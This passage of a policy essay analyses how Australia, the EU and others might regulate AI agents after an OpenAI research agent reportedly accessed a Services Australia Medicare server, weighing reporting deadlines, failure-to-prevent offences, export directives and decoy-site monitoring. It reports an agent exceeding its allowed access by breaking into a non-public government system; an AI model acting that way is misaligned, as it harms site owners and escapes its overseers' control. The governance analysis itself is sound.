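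The announced scope still leaves out many agents. A developer that sells nothing in Australia could test an agent on Australian websites without having to report to the government. The duties also may not cover an operator that runs agents on another organisation's model. When the UK's AI Security Institute lost control of agents during its tests, the institute held the logs because it was the operator, but Anthropic and OpenAI had made the models. A reporting duty on developers alone would fall on companies that might not know what had happened.

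### How much a reporting deadline would help

Australia's Cyber Security Act already requires certain businesses to report ransomware payments, generally within 72 hours (Australian Government, 2024). That duty falls on the victim of an attack. The planned reporting duty would fall on the company whose agent caused the incident, which has more to lose by reporting it.

In Australian time, the agent gained access to Medicare on 19 June, OpenAI had documented the access by 12 August, and it emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the access. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew, and at least 29 passed afterwards. A 72-hour notification deadline that started when OpenAI found out would have brought the email forward by at least 26 days, but it would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to discover the access.

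To shorten that period, the law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents while they run. The planned duty to maintain security controls might cover monitoring, but this is unclear from its summary.

Even a prompt report may be too slow to protect the website. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Australia's cyber security minister, Tony Burke, as saying that exploiting a security flaw used to take about two and a half years and now takes about 10 hours with AI. If he is right, a second agent could exploit the same flaw well within 72 hours. The government also needs an inbox for these reports and someone to monitor it at night.

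The law must also define "incident". If the definition covered every request that broke a site's usage policy, OpenAI might have had to report hundreds of thousands of them in June, and officials could have missed the one that mattered. If it covered only proven damage, the Medicare access might not have qualified. A sensible definition would include any access to non-public files and any attempt to exploit a security flaw, with similar attempts grouped into one report.

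### A crime of failing to prevent harm

It is unclear whether the Medicare access broke any Australian law, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended it. Burke told reporters that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

The "failure to prevent" offence in recommendation 8 is meant to close this gap. As Information Age describes it, a company would be guilty if:

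1. it is responsible for developing an AI model;
2. the model engages in harmful conduct;
3. the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

The company could be guilty even if no one there intended the harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company can be guilty when an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this.

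In a case like the Medicare one, the argument would be about the third element. A prosecutor could ask why a model without the usual safeguards had access to the open internet, and whether anyone was watching for break-ins. The company could reply that nobody had seen an agent do this before, but that defence has become much weaker since the incidents of 2026.

The offence would work badly in some other cases. It applies to the developer even if another organisation runs the agent, so an operator that switched off the safeguards might escape liability. It could also make a company responsible for what strangers do with its open-weight model, although the company can no longer change or withdraw the copies they downloaded. A court might reasonably consider only what such a company did before release.

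The recommendations also conflict with each other. A report that an agent has broken into a website could become the first piece of evidence against the company that files it. Recommendation 4 suggests protections like those in Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how the government may use what a company tells it about a cyber incident. Strong protection would encourage reports but could make prosecutions harder. One compromise would be to protect only companies that report on time.

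Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the June incident. The AI researcher Toby Walsh said those in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable, because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt. Personal liability would certainly concern executives, but Australia could rarely arrest one who stayed in California, and extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

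### The EU's duty and the Paris Call

The EU's AI Act already applies to companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based, and to some foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. Most foreign developers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine violations since August 2026. The Act sets more specific deadlines, of 2 to 15 days, for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants. The EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules, which would not cover an ordinary booking or research agent.

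| | Australia's plan | EU AI Act, powerful models | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia | Developers that place such models on the EU market | Countries and companies that signed |
| Deadline for reports | "Rapid"; no figure yet | "Without undue delay" | None |
| Maximum penalty | Not yet set | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
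| Status in December 2026 | Bill due in 2027 | In force | Voluntary |

If OpenAI's agent had broken into a French health portal instead, the EU duty might not have applied. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that read some program files and no personal data may have caused none of these. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and this model was internal. A voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits this case better because it asks developers to send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

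Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Europe's problem as "regulatory fit" rather than too few rules, because the EU wrote its rules for human operators and static software. The reporting duty supports their view, since it is better suited to a product that injures a customer than to a research agent that enters a stranger's server.

EU reports also go to European authorities, with no duty to warn a victim in Australia. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that month that the signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. Meta's absence matters particularly for agent traffic because its Muse agent sends most of the recognised requests. The Call sets no deadline, so a signatory that took four weeks to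 send an alert, as OpenAI did with Australia, would not clearly have broken its promise.

Many governments would also have few existing arrangements to build on. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Exchanging information across borders was another of the clearest gaps. The study cannot reflect secret arrangements, and it predates the Paris Call and Australia's announcement.

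### Orders from the home country

A company's home state has the most direct control over it, because the state's courts and police can reach the company's offices, staff and usually its computers. For example, in 2026 a US export-control directive made Anthropic suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees.

In practice, this rule aimed only at foreigners disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. Csernatoni and Pawlak do not explain why, but a likely reason is that an AI company seldom knows its customers' nationalities. It can usually see an email address, a payment card and a source address, but none of these proves nationality. Blocking a shared cloud address has a similar effect, because it stops every business that uses the address.

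The directive was still in effect when Csernatoni and Pawlak published their paper on 6 July. On 9 November Anthropic released a successor model, Fable 5.2, for general use, and offered Mythos 5.2 to organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research that applied for it. It is unclear from the releases alone whether the government had withdrawn the directive, replaced it or agreed conditions with the company.

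An order like this works much faster and more completely than a filter at another country's network boundary, at least when only the developer hosts the model. But the directive restricted who could use the models, not which websites their agents could visit. An American employee of Anthropic could presumably still have run an agent that attacked an Australian portal. To protect Australia, the United States would have had to order the company to keep its agents away from certain sites, or to stop the experiment.

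A developer's home state uses its power over the developer for its own purposes. Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude that one government can abruptly change who has access to advanced models, and they want Europe to depend less on American ones. An Australian hospital that relied on a suspended model would have lost access through no fault of its own, and the Australian government could have done little except complain to the US government.

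### Three operators

The approach works best on a large developer with local business, such as OpenAI in Australia. Such a company has revenue to lose, a reputation to protect and staff who can answer questions. It also operates its own agents, so it has the logs needed for a useful report. If it refused to report, the regulator could fine it and perhaps restrict its sales. Even so, the government would rarely know about an incident that the company did not report.

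Suppose the five-person travel company in Brazil has no Australian customers, but its agent, which runs on OpenAI's model, overloads an Australian tourism database. Australia's planned duties would not cover the company because it is not a frontier developer. Australia could claim authority because of the damage, but pursuing the case in Brazil would probably cost more than any fine.

OpenAI would be a more practical target. Australia could require large developers that host models to accept complaints about their business customers, pass them on and suspend customers that ignore repeated warnings. This single duty would reach thousands of small operators. However, a developer might suspend a small customer after one mistaken complaint, because the customer is worth less to it than avoiding trouble with a regulator. The Brazilian company would need a chance to reply before being suspended,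 except when an attack was under way.

The third operator is anonymous, runs a downloaded open-weight model on a home computer, and has rented a home connection in Sydney to hide their address. They will not report themselves, and no company hosts the model. Australia might find them through the company that rents out the connection, if that company keeps records and cooperates. Otherwise a duty on senders achieves nothing in this case, and the website has to rely on its own logins, rate limits and repairs.

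### Do reporting duties work better than filters?

The Medicare case supports reporting duties over network filtering. Equipment at Australia's network boundary probably could not have distinguished the agent's visit from an ordinary encrypted connection to a public statistics site. Services Australia began to investigate only after OpenAI emailed it with information that no filter could have provided, including that the visitor was an AI model and what it had done on the server. Reporting duties also do not interrupt innocent people's connections.

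The main objection is that these duties reach only companies willing to cooperate. Even companies that do business in a country may be slow to respond. A week before Australia's age rules took effect, Reuters reported a review that found more than half of the AI services it covered had not publicly committed to complying, despite the threat of an A$49.5 million fine. Some may have complied without saying so.

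The objection is weaker than it looks for agents, because much of the known trouble in 2026 came from identifiable companies doing routine research. These companies did not want to attack anyone and could have stopped their agents. Duties on Meta and OpenAI alone would cover most recognised agent traffic. The objection is decisive for people who intend harm, but a national filter would probably miss many of them too, especially if they used domestic relays.

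A reporting duty can also reward a company for not looking for break-ins. OpenAI found the Medicare access by searching billions of old runs, and as a result had to apologize and face a parliamentary hearing. A competitor that never searched would have had nothing to report. The law should therefore require companies to keep their agents' logs for a fixed period, search them for break-ins, and let independent evaluators check a sample.

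Regulators could also set up decoy websites with deliberate weaknesses and see whether companies report what their agents do there. If a company's signed requests showed that its agent had broken into a decoy and the company did not report it, the regulator would have good evidence that the company was either failing to monitor its agent or withholding what it found.
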